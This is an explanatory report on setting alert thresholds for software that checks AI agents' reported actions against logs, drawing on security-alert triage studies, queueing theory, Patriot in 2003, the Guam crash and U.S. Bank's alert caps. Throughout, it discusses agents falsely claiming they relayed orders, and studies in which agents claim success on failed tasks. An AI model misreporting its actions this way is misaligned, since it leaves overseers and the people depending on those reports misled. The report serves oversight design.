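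Counting alerts would work poorly for a reconciler, because attacks in this data presumably set off many alerts at once, whereas an order that an agent reported but never sent produces one mismatch. If the sorter drops that mismatch, no other alert will reveal the misreport. The centre would need a different simple method to compare the sorter against, such as ranking by severity alone.

### Limits on waste and limits on misses

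A command can set a limit that a sorter must not exceed, and the choice of limit matters a great deal. Ghifiardi and Rachman allowed no more than 10% of the alerts sent to analysts to be harmless. Three quite different sorters met this limit when each picked its top 32 of the 503 patterns. But they picked almost entirely different patterns, so the choice of sorter would determine which threats an analyst saw.

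The limit also doesn't measure how many threats are left unreviewed. The best sorter reportedly wasted no reviews until it had selected about 11,000 alerts, but the data contained 37,205 threats, so at least 70% of them had not been selected. The claim of no wasted reviews is also doubtful. When the researchers scored individual alerts instead of patterns, only 49.7% of the same sorter's selections were threats, about what random selection would give, though they regard the scores for individual alerts as unreliable because so many alerts tie.

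*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system designed to limit missed threats, in which a language-model agent closes security alerts at a large company by following a few pages of written rules. Another model drafts the rules from 100 past alerts of one type and repeatedly revises them based on the agent's mistakes on those alerts. The system accepts a set of rules only if the agent, following it, closes none of the real threats among the 100 alerts. If several sets pass, the system picks the one that gets the most alerts right. If none passes, every alert goes to a person.

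The researchers then tried the accepted rules on 150 later alerts of each type. The last column below is calculated from their recall and accuracy figures, which are averages of three runs.

| Type of alert | Threats among the 150 | Recall without rules | Recall with rules | Accuracy with rules | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 98% | 100% | 63% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 77% | 81% | 78% | 76% |
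| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 83% | 100% | 54% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The results favour REFINE's approach over tuning for accuracy. On the credential alerts, a rival method that aimed only at accuracy reached 87%, compared with REFINE's 54%, but it closed about half of the real threats. On the suspicious programs, another rival caught 99% of threats in the past data but only 58% in the later data. The agent caught 77% with no rules, so tuning to past alerts had made it miss more threats.

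On suspicious programs, REFINE's rules missed none of 40 past threats but then let the agent close about 12 of 60 new ones, which the guarantee does not rule out. The rules are accepted only if they score perfectly on past alerts, so that score is no evidence of how they will do on new ones. Later alerts provide little evidence about the rarer types, because a sorter that catches only 55% of threats still has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row.

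The guarantee also doesn't account for analysts' mistakes, because Chen and colleagues treated the analysts' everyday decisions as correct. If analysts had routinely dismissed a certain kind of threat, rules that closed those alerts would have been scored as correct too. At the invented centre, if officers had learned to accept late logs without question, the rules would do the same. The study also left out attackers who write alerts to fool the rules, and tools that fail or return wrong answers.

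The agent also made errors under new conditions, though some were safe. Among the later credential alerts, 88% of the harmless ones came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier data. The agent closed 88% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47% from unfamiliar ones, and sent the rest to analysts. Those extra reviews wasted analysts' time but did not hide any threats. With the suspicious programs, the agent made the opposite error and closed alerts that needed review, and nothing in the past data had indicated that it would.

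If the centre's sorter performed as REFINE did on suspicious programs, it would leave officers 33 of the day's 100 alerts, 13 of them about misreports. They would spend five and a half hours reviewing instead of 17, but three more misreports would go unseen every day. That could be worthwhile for requests for paper and tyres, since officers would gain time for everything else, but it would be terrible for relayed orders. A sensible arrangement is to let software close alerts only in the lower severity tiers and have a person read every alert in the top one.

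The centre would also struggle to test any rules in the top tier, for the same reason it would struggle to calibrate scores there. False reports of relayed orders may be so rare that collecting even eight, the number of past threats behind REFINE's credential rules, would take weeks.

### When the sorter believes the agent

Security alerts mostly describe what sensors recorded. An alert about an agent's claim also includes the agent's own account, and confident wording in that account may sway a language model that reads the alert, as it swayed the judges in Advani's study.

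In a similar case, REFINE drafted a revision of its credential rules that had the agent dismiss an alert if the program showed four signs of being trustworthy. Accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but the agent now closed two of the eight real threats. REFINE rejected the draft only because it could check the new rules against labelled threats. A recipient, an exact time and a message number can also make an agent's report look trustworthy, but a false report can contain all three.

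Shared errors do the most harm where a person is supposed to catch the sorter's mistakes. Suppose the sorter wrongly closes one in five misreports, and the officer who rereads closed alerts would miss one in five if they reviewed every misreport. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of misreports get past both. If the same confident sentences mislead both, up to 20% do. Reading the sorter's paraphrase of the agent's account can create this problem, because the officer is then no longer judging the evidence separately.

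The sorter should therefore work from the extracted fields and the tools' records, without the agent's surrounding prose. If an agent writes that the link was down and the log entry will arrive shortly, the sorter should check the link's state in the network monitor. If the link was up all morning, the excuse counts against the claim. Mayoral-Vilches's result suggests that a model that sees only the type of mismatch and a rough count may do worse than chance, so the sorter also needs the claimed recipient and quantity, the matching log entries, the task the agent received, and the usual delay for that tool. After deciding what the records support, the officer can read the agent's full message in case the reconciler misread the claim.

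## How should thresholds change when operations speed up?

The invented centre's 100 alerts a day average about four an hour. During an attack or a withdrawal, staffs issue more orders and file more requests, so their agents make more claims. Suppose the rate rises from 83 claims an hour to 240. With the same reconciler and threshold, alerts rise to 12 an hour. The extra traffic also slows the network, so more log entries arrive late. If this raises the share of true claims that trigger an alert from 4.2% to 5.1%, the officers get 14 alerts an hour, and the share of alerts that concern misreports falls from 16% to 14%.

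There is also less time to put things right, perhaps 20 minutes instead of the 50 in the recall example.

### A queue close to its limit

An officer who spent the usual ten minutes on each alert during a surge would fall behind at once. Suppose one officer instead makes a shorter check that takes four minutes on average, and so can clear 15 alerts an hour. If 12 alerts arrive an hour, each takes an average of 20 minutes from arrival to decision. If arrivals rise by a sixth, to 14 an hour, that average triples to 60 minutes.

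The formula behind these figures is

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of alerts the officer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The delay depends on the gap between the two, which shrinks from three alerts an hour to one. Some gap is necessary because alerts come in bunches, and an officer can't save up the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next rush. The averages also hide a wide spread. At 12 an hour, 8% of alerts are still undecided after 50 minutes, and at 14 an hour 43% are.

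The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the officer takes alerts in order of arrival. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average delay would fall from 60 minutes to 32. If a broken link set off 30 mismatches at once, delays would be longer. The figures are long-run averages. At 14 alerts an hour, a queue takes days to settle, so the average delay would be shorter in a surge that starts with an empty queue and lasts only a few hours. Above 15 an hour there is no long-run average, because the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

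Suppose that 2 of the 14 hourly alerts are top tier, and the officer always takes those first but never interrupts a review in progress. When a top-tier alert arrives, the officer is busy 14/15 of the time, and an unfinished review has four minutes left on average, so the average wait for the current review to finish is 3.7 minutes. Other top-tier alerts may be ahead of it, which raises the average wait to 3.7 / (1 − 2/15), or 4.3 minutes. Its own review takes another four minutes, for a total of about 8 minutes.

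| Alerts an hour | Order of review | Average time, top tier | Average time, other tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | By arrival | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 14 | By arrival | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 14, of which 2 top tier | Top tier first | 8 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 26, of which 2 top tier | Top tier first | 9 minutes | Grows without limit |
| 14, of which 12 top tier | Top tier first | 23 minutes | Nearly 5 hours |

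Handling top-tier alerts first leaves the average delay across all 14 alerts at 60 minutes, but shifts the delay to the alerts where waiting does the least harm. It protects the top tier from almost all of the delay, even when the number of other alerts doubles. This protection weakens if most alerts are top tier, as they might be near a front line.

### Spending scarce minutes

When alerts arrive faster than officers can clear them, the command also has to decide which ones to give up. Suppose that checking an alert takes m minutes and prevents its expected loss, p × L. If an officer spends a minute on an alert that avoids one unit of loss per minute while another that avoids six is waiting, moving that minute to the second alert gains five units. No such gain is left once officers take alerts in order of

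loss avoided per minute = p × L / m

The table applies this to the three alerts from the earlier ranking, with invented review times.

| The agent's claim | Expected loss | Minutes to check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relayed a recall order | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| It isolated an infected host | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| It filed a supply request | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |

Review time can change the order in which alerts are reviewed. If the network monitor let an officer check the host in one minute, reviewing that alert would avoid ten units a minute, so it would go first.

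The officers work down the list until their time runs out. Let c be the loss avoided per minute by the last alert they reach. An alert is then worth reviewing if p × L / m is at least c, so its probability threshold is

p ≥ c × m / L

This is the earlier cost-based threshold with the cost of a needless alert set to c × m, the loss that spending those minutes elsewhere could have prevented. In a surge, c rises because more alerts need attention in the same amount of time.

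| The agent's claim | Quiet day (c = 0.2) | Surge (c = 0.8) | Heavy surge (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relayed a recall order | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| It isolated an infected host | 4% | 16% | 60% |
| It filed a supply request | 60% | No review | No review |

Every threshold rises by the same factor, but the threshold for orders starts so low that it stays low. Officers review the recall claim, which has a 3% chance of being false, in all three columns. They stop reviewing the host (20%) in the heavy surge and the supply request (90%) as soon as the surge begins. The easiest change for the command would be to raise a single threshold for everything to 50%, but this would do the most harm, because officers would then review only the supply request, the least important of the three.

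The ranking also depends on how much time is left. L should include only the harm that a review can still prevent, so checking the recall order has no value once the guns have fired. An officer should sometimes review a lower-ranked alert first because it will expire sooner. For example, an alert that expires in ten minutes should go before one that can wait an hour, even if reviewing the first avoids four units of harm a minute and reviewing the second avoids six, because that order leaves time for both.

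### Relieving the queue in other ways

A command can also reduce the number of alerts, add reviewers or give them more time, and each of these has a cost.

A short waiting period removes alerts caused by late logs. Suppose 6 of the 14 hourly alerts concern late entries, 4 of which arrive within five minutes. If the reconciler holds every missing-record mismatch for five minutes, 10 alerts an hour reach the officer, and the average time falls from 60 minutes to 12, or 17 with the wait included. Mismatches in which the log contradicts the claim, such as 400 litres against 4,000, gain little from waiting and should go straight to the officer.

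A five-minute wait is harder to justify for the top tier, because it adds a lot to an average of eight minutes and the order may never have gone out. The reconciler should hold a top-tier mismatch only if the action that depends on it is not due soon. The waiting period also has to be adjusted to the network's current delays. If the surge raises log delays to 15 minutes, a five-minute wait removes very few alerts and delays all the others.

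Deferring low tiers to a later batch saves more time. If officers set aside 8 alerts an hour for six hours, they have 48 to clear afterwards. With new alerts arriving at the normal four an hour, one officer working at the faster pace would need about four and a half hours to catch up. That delay is harmless for spare tyres due next week. For diesel due at 18:00, the site may run short before officers review the batch, so the command should defer only claims that would have consequences after that review.

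Another reviewer helps most when the queue is nearly full. At 14 alerts an hour, a second officer working from the same queue would cut the average time from 60 minutes to about 5. But that officer must leave another job at the busiest moment and must already know how to review alerts.

Slowing the agents works for the same reason. Cutting claims by a seventh reduces alerts from 14 an hour to 12 and the average time to 20 minutes. The agents also do less work, so a command should pause the ones that write routine summaries and keep the ones that relay orders running.

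The last option is to hold the dependent action. The artillery would not fire until somebody had a receipt for the recall order or had reached the patrol by radio. This gives the strongest protection against an irreversible mistake, because the shelling waits for the check however long the queue is. But the delay can let a target escape, and a log failure could stop the artillery from firing at all, so a commander needs a way to override the hold.

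### Letting software adjust to the load

Software can make some of these changes automatically as the load varies. Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations of centres that review network security alerts, run by researchers at George Mason University and the Army Research Laboratory. Their software reassigned staff and alerts but did not change alert thresholds, so the evidence applies only indirectly to a reconciler.

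*Dynamic Scheduling of Cybersecurity Analysts for Minimizing Risk Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesan, Jajodia and colleagues, 2016) compared fixed staffing, planned from the average daily number of alerts, with a system that also called in extra analysts. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which decisions work best. The paper defined risk as the share of significant alerts that no analyst examined thoroughly. The adaptive system lowered this risk and spread it more evenly between days, though some of the gain presumably came from the extra analysts.

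Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, modelled an alert-inspection centre using past data from a real one. The modelled centre received 1,919 alerts an hour on average and could inspect 1,920, so it had almost no spare capacity. It could also make 28,800 extra inspections every two weeks, about 4.5% of its normal capacity, and software decided when to use them. The centre wanted alerts to take no more than an hour on average and regarded anything over four hours as unacceptable.

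The researchers then had a second program time surges to do as much harm as possible. As long as the extra alerts did not outnumber the reserve, the average delay stayed under three hours even in the worst of 500 runs. Under simple rules that called in help whenever the backlog passed a fixed limit, it rose to between three and four hours. Shah and colleagues still consider such rules a serious candidate because people can understand them. When the surge was even modestly larger than the reserve, the reserve ran out and delays passed four hours. The second program could also use hostile surges to exploit one of the software's built-in assumptions, until the researchers retrained the software on such cases.

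A related simulation shows how reactive rules can make matters worse. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, simulated three security centres with 10, 15 and 15 analysts over 14 days. The centres faced an average of seven disruptions, such as a 40% rise in alerts for eight hours, or a newly found vulnerability that made each investigation take five times as long. A centre in trouble first cancelled training and report writing, which took up 20% of its analysts' time, and called in a manager. After that, it could send alerts to the other two.

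The researchers drew up rules from conversations with managers, under which a centre sent alerts to another centre whenever its delay crossed into a worse colour band. The first centre's surplus pushed the second over its limit, the second then did the same to the third, and the third passed work back to the first. All three ended up in the red band, in what the researchers call a tug-of-war. The learned policy moved fewer alerts at a time, but more often, and kept the three delays close together. All three centres still approached their limits by the end, because more alerts had arrived than they could inspect between them.

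These simulations measure average delay and count every alert alike, so a centre could meet its target while its most severe alerts waited longest. A smaller backlog is also weak evidence, because it too counts every alert alike. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia (2024) report a 60.16% smaller backlog over an eight-hour shift on data from a real centre. Their system removed some alerts that it judged benign, grouped similar ones and matched them to suitable analysts. The smaller backlog doesn't show whether the removed alerts were benign.

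A reconciler that adjusts its own threshold could oscillate as the three centres did. Suppose it raises the threshold whenever more than 20 alerts are waiting and lowers it whenever fewer are. A higher threshold doesn't remove alerts already in the queue, so the queue is still long at the next check and the threshold goes up again. By the time the officers catch up, almost no mismatch raises an alert. The threshold then drops step by step until more than 20 alerts are waiting again. Separate trigger points, such as raising the threshold at 20 alerts and lowering it only at 5, would damp the swings, as would a minimum time between changes.

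Small, frequent adjustments suit thresholds less well than alert sharing between centres, where they worked well. Officers learn what the absence of an alert means at a given setting, and they can't keep up if the setting changes every ten minutes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) deals with a similar problem in network defence by penalising its software for each change of policy, since reassigning teams and retuning systems takes effort.

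### Busy periods, faults and attacks

Alerts can also multiply because something has gone wrong. The table compares a busy period with a faulty update that makes agents misreport ten times as often, assuming the reconciler still catches 80% of misreports.

| Situation | Claims an hour | Alerts an hour | Alerts per 100 claims | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 83 | 4 | 5 | 16% |
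| Busy period with slower logs | 240 | 14 | 6 | 14% |
| Faulty update | 83 | 10 | 12 | 68% |

Software that counts only alerts would treat the last two rows as busy periods and raise the threshold. That is the wrong response after the faulty update, because two alerts in three are real. The number of alerts per 100 claims distinguishes the two cases before anyone reviews an alert. It doesn't distinguish a faulty update from a broken link, which also raises that number, but a broken link mostly produces missing records from one place. An opponent who knew that the threshold rose with the queue would also have a reason to lengthen the queue.

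Thresholds can adapt to officers' decisions as well as to the length of the queue. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025) describes software that handles some alerts itself and passes the rest to analysts. If its rules for passing alerts on are fixed after training, it can keep sending analysts alerts like those they have already dealt with many times. The paper proposes software that keeps learning from analysts' responses. In a surge, this could spare officers from repeatedly tracing the same late log, but it would also apply a hurried officer's mistake to every similar alert.

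### Patriot in 2003

The closest military evidence on alarm settings in combat concerns Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The case is useful because Patriot's settings had been designed for a different kind of war. It isn't a reason to issue fewer discrepancy alerts, because a Patriot false alarm can kill an aircrew, while a needless discrepancy alert wastes a few minutes.

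Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where operators could influence it.

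The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. Eight of the missile engagements were clear successes and the ninth was a probable one. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units also fired on two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements were mistakes.

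The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, which Patriot classified as a missile that homes in on radar. The board of inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the classification criteria were very broad, because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. A waiting period might therefore have saved the two airmen, but accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The board's estimate is about a minute, and Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than ten seconds.

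The broad criteria were only one of several causes. The aircraft's identification transponder had failed without the crew knowing. The battery also could not see the wider air picture because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Commanders then tried a hold by having units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley recounts that the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the units below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. The hold failed because one general command released it for every target, without anyone confirming the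 particular track. A hold on the artillery should end only when somebody confirms that particular recall order.

After the second loss, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, which effectively removed them from combat. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017, which shows that settings adopted in an emergency can remain long after it ends.

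### Settings chosen in advance

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. For a reconciler, this could mean that a command prepares a few named settings in advance, such as routine, surge and degraded network, and a commander selects one. Each setting would fix the cut-off for every tier, the waiting periods, which alerts go into the later batch and which actions need confirmation. People can rehearse these settings and know which one is in force. However, switching settings by hand is slower than automatic adjustment, and the commander has to choose when most distracted, perhaps from a list that doesn't fit the situation.

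It seems best to let software make some changes and leave others to a person. Software can safely reorder the queue minute by minute and move the cut-off for low tiers within limits the commander has approved. A person should decide whether to raise the top tier's threshold or lengthen its waiting period. When the load changes, the software can propose a new setting and show the number of claims and the alerts per 100 claims, so the commander can judge whether the cause is a busy period or a fault. Every alert screen should display the current setting, because the officer who ordered the launchers to ready apparently had the wrong setting in mind.

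A surge setting should also expire, say after six hours, unless the commander renews it. When it expires, the mismatches it kept from the officers should go into the later batch, starting with those whose consequences are still to come. Staffs need to practise switching to the surge setting and back. Hawley reports that conditions like those behind the two shootdowns still arose all too often in a 2006 test of Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq, and that the crews had completed their scheduled training events without reaching the required standard.

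## Can tuning that spares operators hide the rare serious misreports?

Officers notice every needless alert, because each one takes them ten minutes, but they don't notice a misreport that raises no alert. A command that tunes its reconciler in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about needless alerts, and it can hide its most serious misreports while its figures improve. Aviation officials on Guam and managers at an American bank both switched off alerts they needed. Hospitals, however, have cut their alarms sharply without any measured harm.

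### How a bad rule can improve the figures

Suppose the invented centre's agents make 1,000 misreports over 50 days, and the reconciler catches them all but also raises 4,000 needless alerts. Ten of the misreports are serious because an agent said it had relayed an order when it hadn't. All ten appear as timing mismatches, meaning the reconciler found no log entry by the expected time. The other 990 concern matters such as paper and tyres, and none is a timing mismatch. Of the needless alerts, 1,990 are timing mismatches caused by late log entries for true claims. The officers are tired of tracing late logs, so the command writes a rule suppressing all timing mismatches.

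| Measure over 50 days | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Needless alerts | 4,000 | 2,010 |
| Precision | 20% | 33% |
| Recall, all misreports | 100% | 99% |
| Recall, serious misreports | 100% | 0% |

The officers have 40% fewer alerts to read, and a larger share of them are real. Overall recall falls by only one point because it counts every misreport equally and 990 of them are trivial. The command would not see this fall, because it knows only about the misreports it has caught. It has caught 990 since the rule came in, so it would calculate its recall as 100%.

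Counting harm gives a very different result. If each false report of a relayed order does 1,000 units of harm, as in the earlier ranking, and each of the other misreports does one, the 1,000 misreports could do 10,990 units of harm. The rule hides the misreports responsible for 10,000 of those units, or 91%. Before the rule, reviewing a timing alert, the kind officers found most wasteful, prevented an average of five units of harm, about 15 times the third of a unit prevented by reviewing any other alert.

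Trivial misreports may well outnumber serious ones in practice. In Advani's AppWorld data, agents claimed success in 94.5% of failures on music tasks but 65.2% of failures on shopping tasks. The shopping tasks involved placing orders and making payments, and Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when an agent has to change something. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how many misreports of each kind a command would get, but they give some reason to expect fewer false claims where the action matters more.

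The ten serious misreports might be in the suppressed class by chance, but bad links also give a reason to expect them there. The same links that cause many needless alerts by delaying log entries can also cause serious failures, because they stop some orders from going out and the units with the worst links are often the ones nearest the enemy. Raising a threshold would at least leave the strongest mismatches in the queue, whereas a suppression rule drops a mismatch that scores 0.99 along with one that scores 0.61.

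Such a rule is also hard to correct. The command corrects its scores using claims that officers have checked, but nobody checks a suppressed mismatch, so after a year the file of confirmed misreports contains no recent timing cases. Anyone who recalibrates the reconciler from that file will conclude that timing mismatches are harmless. Checks made before the rule was adopted may also mislead. Only one timing alert in 200 was real, so an officer who checked 200 of them would have had a 37% chance of finding no misreports.

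A narrower rule would avoid most of this damage. If 300 of the 2,000 timing alerts concern relayed orders, including all ten serious misreports, the command can keep those 300 and suppress the other 1,700. Alerts then fall by 34% instead of 40%, and the reconciler still catches all 1,000 misreports. This works only if the severity ranking puts the right claims in the top tier.

### Guam's low-altitude warning

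The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, uses software called the minimum safe altitude warning system. It alerts a controller when an aircraft drops below a safe height or seems about to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, called for this kind of help after an airliner crashed near Miami in 1972. The controller had noticed a strangely low altitude on the radar but believed the aircraft was in no immediate danger.

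On Guam, the system originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In March 1993, FAA technicians prepared new software that switched off the warning within 54 nautical miles, to stop numerous nuisance alarms. Only a ring one nautical mile wide, 3.6% of the original area, was still covered. The airport was far inside the area where the warning was switched off.

The change was supposed to last only until someone found a better solution. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's Technical Center reportedly agreed to it, but nobody documented the agreement. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) records that the FAA later could not explain the specific reasons for the change.

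The FAA had already received a warning about this practice. In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City struck transmission cables in an area where the FAA had switched off the alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and in October 1993 the FAA replied that it had changed its guidance. The NTSB accepted that response in January 1994, the same month the Technical Center delivered the new software to Guam.

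The ring came into use in February 1995. That July, an FAA inspection team noted in its report that the warning was switched off. The FAA had no established policy on this, so the team listed it as an "informational" item, which required no action. The team also wrote that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but investigators could not find one. In the same month, the FAA reviewed Guam as part of a national check of the system's settings. It reported that the zones around the runway approaches were correctly aligned at every site, but correct alignment would not help if the warning inside those zones was off. A new version of the software in April 1996 kept the ring, and an inspection report in April 1997 did not mention the ring.

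Early on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, flew into a hill about three nautical miles from its destination airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. The captain became confused about whether the beam was working and descended below two of the minimum altitudes too early.

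The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and carry out the approach properly, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor and cross-check it. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The NTSB also listed the FAA's decision to switch off the warning and its failure to manage the system adequately as a contributing factor.

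After the crash, FAA staff and investigators ran the flight through the system with its original settings. The system raised a visible and audible alert as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this would have left enough time for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because three people would have had to act correctly. The approach controller had stopped watching the flight and was on the phone to another centre when the alert would have sounded, although the call ended eight seconds later. A separate radar display with no audible alarm showed a warning from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, and the controller apparently didn't notice. The pilots also had a ground proximity warning system. According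 to the NTSB's findings, which the FAA has published separately, the first officer properly responded to its callouts by calling for the crew to abandon the approach, but the captain failed to react properly. An alert a minute earlier would have given everyone a much better chance, though it might not have saved the aircraft.

The FAA restored the warning on August 23, 17 days after the crash, by adjusting its settings to reduce false alerts. The better solution that staff had been waiting for since 1993 was therefore largely a matter of changing settings. In October the system still produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day, fewer than one an hour, which controllers could presumably have tolerated.

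Sites other than Guam also had hidden faults. The FAA rechecked the system across the country and found that staff at Fayetteville, North Carolina, had never adapted it to a newly installed radar. Test flights at 23 sites revealed another switched-off area, at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about. A review of ten sites found three where staff had entered altitudes measured from the ground instead of from sea level. At two of those three, the warning heights were hundreds of feet too low. The FAA needed special checks to find these faults because a system that is switched off or set too low gives no warning, and a working system also gives none when there is nothing to report. The FAA then added the system to its routine inspections, began regular test flights, and started setting up central control of software changes.

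### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

American banks must file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, about transactions that look criminal. These reports record a suspicion, not a proven offence. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, used software to raise alerts about unusual transactions, and its investigators decided which ones to report.

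The software's vendor had recommended a fixed number of alerts a month instead of a threshold based on risk, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). Although the bank was growing, it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also had 22 separate rules for finding suspicious patterns, and capped alerts from the six that usually raised the most.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) found that the bank kept these caps because they let it employ fewer investigators. One employee had warned in writing that the number of alerts the bank reviewed depended more and more on staffing alone. In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. The caps worked like the fixed quota of 100 alerts a day in the earlier example of the invented centre.

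Unlike the FAA, the bank checked what it was missing. From 2007, investigators reviewed a sample of transactions just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, staff calculated that an average of half of the sampled transactions over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The Justice Department's complaint gives a range of 30% to 80%. At those rates, transactions just below the thresholds were clearly worth investigating, and some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. Instead, the bank stopped the sampling in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the tests kept exposing a problem it was not fixing.

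The bank also blocked repeat alerts. Once any of the 22 rules had raised an alert about an account, none of them could raise another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity. This applied even if the first alert had led to a report, so the bank missed new alerts about some of the accounts it had most reason to watch. A limited review of three of the 22 rules in 2013 found that the 90-day block had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been worth investigating.

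Outside consultants later estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports if it had kept its main monthly limit at 1,000 alerts between April 2006 and December 2008 instead of cutting it to 500. That would have required at most 16,500 more alerts, so at least one in 30 would have led to a report. A manager might reasonably have asked whether 29 needless reviews were too many for one suspicion, but could not have had that doubt about a sample in which half the cases led to reports.

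When the bank reviewed old transactions, it filed 1,528 late reports connected with the suppressed alerts, covering more than $318 million in suspicious activity. Reports connected with other failings, such as leaving some money transfers unmonitored, brought the total to 2,121. The true number of missed reports was certainly higher, because each review covered only six months.

FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million in February 2018. The bank could settle it by paying the Treasury $70 million, provided that its parent company also paid what it owed under an agreement with prosecutors, including a $528 million forfeiture. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and the bank's regulator had warned the bank about the caps several times.

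The bank's conduct was worse than careless tuning, because compliance managers kept the caps from the regulator and the chief compliance officer removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. A command with honest officers might have acted on the November 2011 figures. But it would face the same pressure to match the number of alerts to the staff available, and at the bank that pressure outweighed clear evidence. The bank's example is weaker evidence that caps hide the *worst* cases, because FinCEN counted the late reports and the dollars involved but did not compare their seriousness with that of the reports the bank had filed on time.

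### Hospitals that cut alarms safely

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care, cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of hospital monitor alarms required no action, and recent reviews that put the share at up to 94%. Officers at the invented centre are in a similar position to many nurses, because 84% of their alerts are needless.

Boston Medical Center made one of the best-known attempts to reduce hospital alarms. Its staff had noticed that large numbers of trivial alarms often drew attention away from those for life-threatening conditions. In a six-week trial on a general cardiology unit, audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Heart-rate alarms accounted for three quarters of that reduction, falling from 62,793 a week to 3,970, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Medical Center Is Ahead of the Curve on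 Alarm Fatigue*.

The hospital achieved this by raising heart-rate alarms to crisis level, not by ignoring heart rates. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* explains that these alarms had been low-level warnings that stopped by themselves when the patient's heart rate returned to the set range. Nurses often let them stop without dealing with the cause, so the same alarm sounded repeatedly. After the change, a nurse had to respond every time, either by helping the patient or by adjusting the limits to suit that patient. A second nurse had to approve any adjustment.

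Staff also widened the standard limits slightly. The low heart-rate alarm sounded below 45 beats a minute instead of 50, and the high one above 130 instead of 120. Doctors judged this safe. Nurses replaced the electrodes every 24 hours, which reduced false readings, and some minor warnings became silent messages on a screen. Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* notes that the hospital even added an audible alarm for an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation.

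ECRI reports no negative effect on patient safety, and the hospital extended the approach to nine more units. But the trial lasted only six weeks, and the account comes from the hospital's own award entry. If the new settings had caused one serious miss every six months, a trial that short would still have had nearly an 80% chance of containing none. So the doctors' judgement about the limits matters at least as much as the lack of recorded harm.

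Results from another hospital, Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, offer some support. It also widened its alarm limits and allowed a sound only for events that required a rescue. Staff then had fewer emergencies to respond to and moved fewer patients to intensive care, according to MDedge's *Three Tips for Decreasing Alarm Fatigue*. These improvements in patients' outcomes are better evidence than an absence of reported accidents.

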